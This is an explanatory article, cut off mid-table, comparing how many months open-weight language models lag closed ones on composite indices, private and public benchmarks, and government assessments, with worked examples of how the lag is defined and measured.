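# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones: benchmark scores, user experience and task studies as evidence

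## What the gap between open and closed models means

A large language model turns its input into text or code using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that its developer controls, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's products or a paid programming interface (an API).

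Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones for years, but estimates of the delay differ widely. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research by more than 100 experts, put it at up to about a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), put the leading open-weight model 64 days behind on the day its weights came out in November. The estimates differ partly because the models changed between February and November, and partly because people use "gap" to mean a difference in points, a delay in months, or a delay on a particular kind of work.

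### Who makes the models, and what a download includes

The strongest closed models of late 2026 come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies lead in open weights. According to Raschka, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. The other major Chinese developers are Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral also publish weights. "Open" and "closed" describe models rather than companies, because some companies offer both. OpenAI, for example, released two open-weight models in August 2025 while selling access to its better models.

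"Open-weight" also means less than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences also vary. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek's licence permits almost anything, while firms that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass a $20 million threshold. Users who download a model also need the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the programmer Simon Willison, which would take up more than a terabyte even at four bits per parameter. Models small enough for a home graphics card arrive later still than the large open ones.

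Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, anyone who has already saved the files can keep running them or post them elsewhere. The operator of a closed model can also fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Later arguments about safety rely heavily on this irreversibility. It is also convenient for measurement, because an ability becomes freely available on a definite day and stays available.

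### Points and months

The score gap is the simpler measure. It is the best closed score minus the best open-weight score on one test at one date. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite index (one number that combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests), so the score gap was 31 points. Whether that is a large gap depends on the index's scale. The research group Epoch AI reports an average score gap of 8 points for early 2026 on its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To give a sense of scale, it adds that this is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

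Lag puts the difference in units of time. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date D, and the model scores S on some test. Let T be the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It set new highs on several benchmarks. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reached several of the same marks, on 20 January 2025. The releases were 130 days, or about 4.3 months, apart, and Raschka gets the same figure from the Progress Index. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, attributes R1's early arrival to a laboratory that switched to reasoning models extremely quickly, ahead of many American companies. This gap therefore mostly measures how fast one team adopted a new method, and is a poor guide to how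 long that team would need to match a rival's computing power or data.

One weakness of the formula is that its answer depends on S, because a strong new model passes many levels at once. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis scored Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of July 2023, at 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Open developers therefore took at least another year to reach GPT-3.5 Turbo's level. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at launch, because he compares its own, higher score with those of closed models released that spring. SemiAnalysis and Raschka used different tests, but both findings could be true even on a single test.

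The measured lag also depends on the choice of date D. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its website and API and promised the weights by 27 July 2026. Until the weights appear, such a model is closed for this purpose, and counting from the announcement makes the lag look shorter than it was. The lag also depends on how "at least S" is defined when scores have error bars. Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 is four months if the older closed model only has to be not significantly better than the open-weight model, and six if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher.

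The measured gap also depends on whether it is counted on the open model's release date or later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December Raschka put it 93 days behind, because the closed model it equals (Claude Fable 5.1) was 29 days older. Under the definition above, the lag is 64 days. The 93 days is the current age of the match, which rises by one every day until a better open-weight model arrives. If open developers produced a new leader every P months, each L months behind on its first day, the age of the match would climb from L to L + P and then drop back, averaging L + P/2. If L is two months and P is three, the average is three and a half months. Epoch AI averages day by day over the first five months of 2026, so its figure includes the wait for a new open leader and Raschka's 64 days does not. The difference between the two figures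 is therefore not evidence of a trend.

### The lag on one kind of work

The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, puts it at four months for general capability, as measured in May 2026, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached on computer security tasks six to seven months earlier.

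The spread in points can be far wider. Amazon (2026) published a table of results when it launched Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. No closed model in the table has reached Kimi's score, so T does not exist. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, the best open-weight score was Ergo's 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable 5.2. Amazon wrote and ran that test and also made Ergo, so the ranking among open-weight models deserves some suspicion, but Amazon had little reason to exaggerate the distance to Fable.

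A large score gap can correspond to a moderate lag when the leading models are improving very fast. The gap here is 52 points, but GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scored only 7.3 on the same test. Unless some older closed model that Amazon left out did much better, closed models passed Ergo's score of 20.5 after that release, so Ergo's lag on very long tasks is at most a little over seven months. A writer can therefore alarm readers by reporting only the score gap, or reassure them by reporting only the lag.

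In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as one distance. He argues that the tasks benchmarks cover change every 12 to 18 months. They started with chat, mathematics and simple code, moved on to harder programming and work in a computer terminal, and are now beginning to include law, accounting and health care. Open developers can keep up on current benchmarks and still be well behind on the work that closed laboratories have just started to train for, which hardly anyone can measure well yet. A single average cannot distinguish this from an equal lag on every task.

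### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones can mean either the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals (the backward-looking lag) or the time until an open-weight model equals today's best closed model (the forward-looking lag). People who plan around the lag, whether they are buying software or defending it, usually want to know the forward-looking figure, but only the backward-looking one is available.

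The o1-preview case shows how the two questions relate. In January 2025, the answer to the backward-looking question was 4.3 months. That was also the answer to the forward-looking question asked in September 2024, but nobody could have known it then. Similarly, no open model has yet matched the 368 points that Claude Fable 5.2 reached, so the lag for that level will be longer than the time elapsed so far, but nobody can yet say by how much.

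Averaging the lags only for closed models that have already been matched, and dating each lag by the closed model's release, doesn't help either. Among closed models released in the last few months, only those that an open-weight model matched quickly are counted. The slower cases drop out of the average, so the lag appears to shrink towards the present even if it is constant. Dating each finished lag by the open-weight model's release is the sensible convention because it avoids this problem, but it gives the backward-looking answer.

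A lag in months can measure how long ago closed models reached the score open-weight models have now, or how long open-weight models will take to reach today's best closed score. The two figures agree only if open-weight models improve as fast as closed models have. Suppose the best open-weight model is 8 points behind the closed frontier, meaning the best score of any publicly available closed model, and that frontier has been rising by 2 points a month. The open-weight model then matches the closed frontier of four months ago. If open-weight models also gain 2 points a month, they will reach today's closed frontier in four months. If they gain 1.6 points a month, they will need five months, and if they gain 1, they will need eight. The first figure is based on past scores, so using it as a prediction requires an assumption about how fast open-weight models will improve.

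### Models that nobody outside can use

The closed frontier includes only models that the public can use. Laboratories train and test models before releasing them, and they never release some. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the true gap. For example, its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased", with no index score, so that system cannot affect the frontier. Raschka gives the same warning about his figures.

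Published lags are measured from the release of a closed model to the date when the public can download an open model of the same level. A closed laboratory may have had a model of that level before the release, so every published lag is a minimum for the time between the laboratory first having an ability and the public being able to download it.

The published lag can understate or overstate how far open developers are behind in engineering, because both open and closed developers hold models back before release. If a closed laboratory tests a model for three months before release and an open developer tests for one, the engineering gap is two months longer than the published lag, and if the holding times are reversed, it is two months shorter. These holding times are mostly secret and probably differ from model to model, so a fixed correction would be guesswork. Changes in holding times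 can also produce false trends. If closed laboratories start holding their models for longer, the published lag shrinks even if no open-weight model has improved. For a customer choosing between products on sale, the published lag is the right number.

### Why different kinds of evidence disagree

Composite indices combine scores from many benchmarks and provide the figures most people quote. Private benchmarks keep their questions from developers, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In preference arenas, people compare two answers, usually without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. Practitioners report how models perform in their daily work, without a scored test. Usage data show which models people choose, which depends on price and habit as much as ability. Studies of long tasks test models on work that would take a skilled person hours or days.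 Specialist tests, especially in computer security, measure a single dangerous or valuable skill.

The furniture test and Amazon's table show that open-weight models trail by more in some areas than in others, so these measures can't all give the same lag. Someone who votes on a short answer to a casual question is also judging something quite different from what an engineer judges after leaving a model to work on a large program overnight.

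Test conditions also affect scores. For long tasks, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and it can do well in one harness and badly in another. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026), a Chinese-language press report from October, listed a DeepSWE score of 61.0 for GLM-5.3, while Amazon's own runs, published in December, produced a score of 69.5. Different versions of the test may explain some of the 8.5-point difference, but it is more than three times the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 in Amazon's DeepSWE results.

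## What composite benchmark indices show

A benchmark stops separating models once the best ones score close to 100%. Most benchmarks reach that point within a few years or even months, so no single test can track the lag from 2023 to 2026. Composite indices avoid this problem by combining many tests. The most quoted are Epoch AI's ECI and the indices of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. For leading open-weight models of 2026, the indices mostly give lags of two to seven months, but some show the lag growing and others show it shrinking.

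### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is steep if a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula resembles one from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who took different tests. In that theory, the formula gives the chance that a person answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results for single questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index.

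Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per index point. A model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 158 should score 69%. Two much stronger models, at 180 and 188, should score 95% and 98%. The difference in ability is 8 points in both cases, but the difference in scores is 19 percentage points in the middle of the curve and less than 3 near the top. Tests that are very easy or very hard for both models therefore give little evidence of which is better.

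The models do not all need to take the same tests. If model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect all three tests. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

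The scores are uncertain partly because Epoch AI requires only four benchmark results per model. It estimates the resulting error by bootstrapping. Hundreds of times, it draws a random sample from its benchmark scores, with repeats, and refits the whole index to see how much each model's score changes. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 17 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Another source of uncertainty is that some scores come from developers, who may publish only their good results. Epoch AI counters this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

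New data can also change older models' scores, because Epoch AI refits everything together. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in the May data and 154.6 in the September data, though the model itself had not changed. At the recent pace of progress, that two-point drop corresponds to about seven weeks of lag.

A single number is a decent summary of a model's performance. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explains about 81% of the variation in scores on average. But the assumption that one number can describe a model is false, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and the number is a poor guide to unusually specialised models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on a benchmark that uses images.

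### Three months, then four

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model when it came out, and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

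In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 for the points and none for the months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly, but the estimates are weak evidence of a change. Four months is well inside the 2025 estimate's interval, and the two estimates use different averages. The 2025 estimate averaged the delay across levels of ability, while the 2026 estimate averaged it across calendar days. The two methods agree if both frontiers rise steadily, which they have not done.

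The four-month figure also looks too short for a gap of 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best models improved by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before. At 15 points a year, a gain of 8 points should take 6.4 months. The September data show a rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, at which the same gain would take 6.9 months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI treats ties, which affects the lag but not the score gap. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the bootstrap refits, even if the closed model is a few points ahead. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag corresponds to only 5 points, so the rule accounts for about 3 points. Without the rule, Epoch AI gets a lag of six months, close to the result of the simple division. The remaining difference is to be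 expected, since the closed frontier rises in jumps and the division assumes a steady rise.

The tie rule resolves every tie in favor of open-weight models, so four months is closer to a lower bound on the lag than to a best guess. The single most likely figure for early 2026 is six months.

### Kimi K2.6, worked through

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's May data. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. Earlier record-holders scored lower, with GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, at 150.2. The lag was therefore 153 days, or five months.

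The published interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom end, the first closed model to match it was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, which puts Kimi 8.4 months behind. At the top end, no closed model had yet reached Kimi's score, and Kimi would have led all models for three days, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out. A range that wide would make the lag estimate useless.

That range is misleading because it varies Kimi's score but holds every closed model's score fixed, when their errors are largely shared. In the same data, the interval extends 7.9 points above the score for Gemini 3 Pro, 7.6 for GPT-5.5 and 7.7 for Kimi. Even GPT-5 has an interval, from 146.4 to 157.6, although Epoch AI set its score at 150 by definition. Much of the width must therefore come from uncertainty about the whole scale, which shifts the models together and barely affects the distances between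 them. Epoch AI's own calculation avoids this problem by comparing two models within the same refit.

The September data have narrower intervals, and no interval for GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0, with an interval from 149.4 to 152.6. The top of that interval again gives a lag of five months, and the bottom gives 8.4 months. The central score also gives five months, but if Kimi had scored 0.8 points lower, the first match would have been GPT-5 Pro and the lag 6.4 months.

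The tie rule shortens the lag. If Gemini 3 Pro's two-point lead counts as a tie, the lag is measured from 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and comes to 4.3 months. A reasonable estimate for this one model is therefore a lag of roughly four to eight months on the ECI, and the central scores give five.

### Artificial Analysis's two indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is much simpler than the ECI. It is a weighted average, and people choose the weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The heaviest tests carry 15% each. One of them, AA-Briefcase, consists of 91 tasks from simulated, weeks-long business projects. Another, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions and penalises invented answers.

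Someone who cares about different work could reasonably weight the tests differently and get a different gap. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) gives the best open-weight model a score of 54 and the best closed one, GPT-5.5, a score of 60. The gap was much wider on some tests. On research-level physics problems, the three leading open-weight models scored 4 to 12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On an earlier set of the factual questions, where wrong answers can push the score below zero, the best of the three scored 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.

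Only AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three to stop a judge from favouring models from its own family. The panels would not remove a preference that all three families share, which could also lower open-weight models' scores.

A year before the April comparison, open-weight models scored 22 on the same index and closed ones 35, a gap of about 13 points. By April the gap had roughly halved, to six points. The top closed score rose 25 points over that year. At that pace, six points is just under three months of progress, about half the lag estimated from the ECI for the same spring.

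Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index as models improve. Otherwise the leading models would bunch together near the top, and the score gap would shrink even if their abilities had not converged. Version 4.0 dropped three tests that AI companies often cite in their marketing, as VentureBeat reported. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, upgraded three tests, removed one and shifted the weights towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. These changes keep the index useful for choosing a model today, but they make a score from April incomparable with one from July.

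A separate Progress Index keeps one scale so that scores can be compared over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses it to track the price of reaching fixed index levels from year to year. Raschka also chose it because it allows comparisons over time.

His series covers selected large releases and gives their lag on the day the weights came out. He reports 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December, in addition to the 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo was not the top open-weight model when it came out, so the 175 days are the lag of the best American open weights. The other four figures show no clear trend.

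On the ECI, too, the measured lag grows until a new open-weight leader comes out, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days by 3 December. On 19 April 2026, the best open-weight score was one that GPT-5 had passed 255 days earlier. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and cut the lag to 153 days.

### Where the indices diverge

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, ran a calculation like Raschka's on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. It covers 23 open-weight models, each of which beat every open-weight model before it. The lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then falls to between 2 and 3.5 months. The table sets these results and Raschka's beside the lags that follow from Epoch AI's September scores, using the same rule of counting back to the first closed model with at least that score.

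| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on the ECI | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.1 months | 2.3 months (Progress) |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 months | 9.8 months (Intelligence 4.1) |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months (Progress) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8.5 months | 2.2 months (Intelligence 4.1) |
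| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months (Intelligence 4.1) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.1 months (Progress) |

The ECI gives a shorter lag than the Intelligence Index for all three older models and a longer one for all three newer models. By the Intelligence Index, the lag has shrunk from ten months to about three, but by the ECI it has grown from 1–3 months to 5–7 months for the open-weight leaders of 2026.

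Some of the disagreement between the indices is an artefact. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 on the ECI and GPT-4o scored 128.8. If GPT-4o had scored 0.2 points higher, Llama's lag would have been 2.3 months on both indices. The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek V3 is also doubtful, because version 4.1 uses hard tests from 2026. Models from 2024 score near the bottom on these tests, where yaroslavvb warns that rankings are noisy.

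The two figures for Kimi K3 differ because of a single closed model. On the ECI, the first closed model to match it is GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and more expensive version of GPT-5.4. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, the first match is GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and the lag is 95 days, the same as Raschka's figure. Part of the disagreement about how far behind open-weight models are is therefore about whether a very expensive model should count as the frontier.

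The difference between the two indices is harder to explain for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scores just below GPT-5 on the ECI, but on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index it equals Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released six months after GPT-5. The most likely cause is the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, while version 4.1 leans towards agentic work. In April, before the change of version, Artificial Analysis scored V4 Pro two points below Kimi K2.6. V4 Pro must have been ahead of Kimi under version 4.1, because yaroslavvb's rule would otherwise have excluded it. V4 Pro, which has the smallest lag in that series, therefore moved ahead of Kimi when Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

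Neither trend is very reliable, but the estimates of the lag's size are more so. On both indices, the best open-weight models of spring and summer 2026 trail closed models by somewhere between two and seven months.

### Whether each era needs its own tests

SemiAnalysis thinks that using one long series is a mistake because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. People write a test to tell apart the models of the day, developers work on it until scores reach the maximum, and then everyone loses interest. A fixed set of tests therefore measures some models on skills that nobody was yet trying to build, and others on skills that every developer mastered long ago.

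SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into three eras and uses different tests for each. For the early scaling era (2022 to 2024), it used school mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programming problems. For the reasoning era (2024 to 2025), it used competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions. For the agentic era (from 2025), it used four tests of programming, web research and work with business tools. Within each era, the best result on each test counts as 100, and the composite is the unweighted average of the test scores.

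SemiAnalysis then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era. They took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which opened the first era, if counted from its launch to developers in March 2023. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1 models, which opened the second. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

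This trend rests on three data points, which depend on the choice of starting model. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts regard it that way, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on its tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Using that figure, the lag still falls, from 17 months to 8.5 to 6, but it no longer halves each time. SemiAnalysis also set the boundaries between eras in hindsight and says it picked the benchmarks partly by taste. The measure covers only the model that opens each era, so it shows how quickly others match a breakthrough, not how far behind they usually are.

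Closed laboratories may also be delaying releases for longer safety testing, which could explain the faster catch-up, but SemiAnalysis replies that delayed releases are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. SemiAnalysis estimates that Claude Fable 5 was released about 114 days after its training ended. If those cases are typical, longer delays do not explain the shorter lag.

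The complaint about eras applies only partly to the ECI. A test that every current model passes is on the flat part of its curve and hardly affects their ranking, so old tests lose influence without being removed. But the formula gives each model only one ability score, so it can't account for a change in the kind of skill that matters. DeepSeek R1 is the clearest example. It was 1.1 months behind on the ECI and 4.3 months behind on the Progress Index. On SemiAnalysis's reasoning tests, it was 12.1 points behind o1 and didn't catch up until its May 2025 update. Which of these results is right depends on which work R1 should have been able to do.

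Choosing tests to suit the era also has a drawback, because developers are currently trying hardest to beat those same tests. Kimi K3, whose weights were released seven weeks after Claude Fable 5 came out, scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agentic composite but 5 points lower on the ECI. SemiAnalysis warns that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on tasks that closely imitate them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. If so, even the ECI understates the gap.

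## Why private tests show a larger gap than public ones

Private benchmarks give some indication of whether open-weight models' public scores come from training for the test. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks. Ihle and colleagues run one of them, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. In spring 2026, the paper put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. The difference of about four months may mean that public scores overstate how well open-weight models compare with closed ones. But the private tests also cover different subjects, and evaluators run them under different conditions.

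### How the 17-benchmark study works

For each benchmark, Ihle and colleagues set a series of threshold scores, usually 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. They then found the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each threshold. The number of months between the two releases was one data point, dated by the open-weight model's release. If the same two models came first at several thresholds of one benchmark, they counted the pair once. This left about 110 data points. They drew one smoothed trend through the points from private benchmarks and another through the points from public ones.

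Almost no benchmark has results for every important model, so someone has to judge, for each threshold, whether an untested model would probably have reached it first and changed the result much. If so, the team discards the data point. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made these judgements and wrote a justification for each, which the team published. Claude also wrote nearly all the code. The researchers checked some of the data by hand and overruled Claude several times, always to include a data point it had rejected. Those data points are the most likely to be missing a better model. A missing open-weight model makes the measured delay too long and a missing closed model makes it too short, so it's hard to say whether overruling Claude lengthened or shortened it.

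In both sets the delay was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and it has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the similar trend is decent evidence that the growth is real, although Ihle and colleagues don't go as far as calling it proof. Excluding non-Chinese open-weight models barely changes the results after July 2024.

The 8 to 10 month figure differs slightly from the lag of the newest open-weight model, because one release can cross many thresholds at once and older closed models were the first to reach the lower ones. A reader asked the team what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro officially scored 40% or 52% on ARC-AGI-2, a private set of visual puzzles. The team agreed that this would add gaps of about five months against closed models from November 2025, and gaps of eight or nine months against older ones. Counting back from V4 Pro's own score would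 give only the five-month gap.

This raises the average on both kinds of test, but probably more on the private ones, because thresholds accumulate when an evaluator tests open-weight models only occasionally. According to the same reader, the newest open-weight model with an official ARC-AGI-2 score at that point was Kimi K2.5, from January. Claude's screening should catch the worst cases, but it can't supply missing scores.

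### What could flatter open-weight models on public tests

The simplest explanation is contamination, where a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists contamination, alongside real progress, as a likely reason why scores keep reaching the maximum. But contamination narrows the gap on public tests only if it affects open-weight models more than closed ones, and closed developers also train on the public web, where benchmark questions circulate. Ihle and colleagues suspect that open developers filter out these questions less thoroughly, but have no direct evidence.

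Benchmark targeting is subtler than training on the test questions themselves. A developer who knows that a popular test consists of small programming faults with automatic checks can generate thousands of similar faults and train on those. The model learns a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that raising a score is expensive but well understood, while making a meaningful new test is much harder. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American closed laboratories do, because they want to appear to be right behind the best closed models. Lambert also thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone. Closed developers also target benchmarks to some extent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which discusses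 AI models in general, compares the practice to coaching a pupil for a college entrance exam.

The market for training material may also contribute to the gap. Models now learn much of their practical skill in environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader. Lambert says a few leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. A follower can then keep up on work for which environments are on sale, including most of what well-known benchmarks cover, and still trail on newer kinds of work. Under this explanation, the public scores are accurate, but they come from areas where followers have had time to buy environments. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, could have a similar effect.

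Differences in subject matter could by themselves explain why the private tests show a larger gap. The public set in the 17-benchmark study is mostly exam questions. It has three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, three tests of school or competition mathematics, two programming tests and Humanity's Last Exam. The private set has research-level mathematics, visual puzzles, trick questions, recall from very long stories, WeirdML, and software tasks that METR, an independent evaluator, ranks by how long they take people. When Ihle and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by subject, reasoning showed the largest gap, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so this result can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of keeping a test private.

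Some public scores also come from the developers themselves, who pick favourable settings. Developers supplied about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, every first crossing of a score threshold by an open-weight model depends on five scores that the team added by hand from public or self-reported sources. Only three of the nine public benchmarks have a single independent evaluator who ran every model the same way.

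An evaluator could separate these explanations by writing new questions of exactly the kind a public benchmark uses. If contamination is the cause, open-weight models' scores should fall more than closed models' scores. If the cause is anything else except self-reporting, scores should change little. The evaluator could also test an unfamiliar kind of work and publish the questions from the start. If open-weight models trail badly there too, secrecy is not why they do worse on private tests. Over the following year, targeting should raise their scores on that test but not on other tests of the same work, while good training environments should raise their scores on all of them. If open developers neglect the subject, the gap should stay the same.

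### Two programming tests, one public and one private

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has come closest to running such an experiment. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two withheld from developers, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's method is similar to the ECI but works on single questions. Every additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a question that V4 Pro gets right half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time.

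On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's suite, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of this six-month difference comes from the choice of tests rather than from inflated scores. When CAISI ran five public science and mathematics tests itself, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four and trailed it by one point on the other, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one of the five. V4 Pro fell behind on three other tests: ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 63% for Opus 4.6), CAISI's private programming test PortBench (44% against 60%), and a computer security test whose questions are public.

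Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the whole result depends on these three tests. CAISI ran only part of the security test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 by a different rule from the official one. They also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple harness, with a fixed budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), although developers train their models to work inside much more elaborate ones. That is a fair criticism of the absolute scores, but it matters for the gap only if a better harness would help open-weight models more, and they offer no evidence that it would. As counterevidence, they cite the ECI, on which the gap has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1. However, V4 Pro itself is 8.5 months behind on the ECI if near-ties don't count as matches.

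CAISI's next general assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. It puts GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Measured the same way on the ECI, the lag is 6.9 months. CAISI's lag is therefore slightly shorter than the ECI's for both assessed models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that private questions alone add four months. This evidence isn't decisive, because the ECI includes some private tests and CAISI's suite is mostly public.

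The scores on the two programming tests are more informative. In SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, a model has to fix reported faults in well-known open-source projects. In PortBench, which is private, it has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
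|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75% | 42% |
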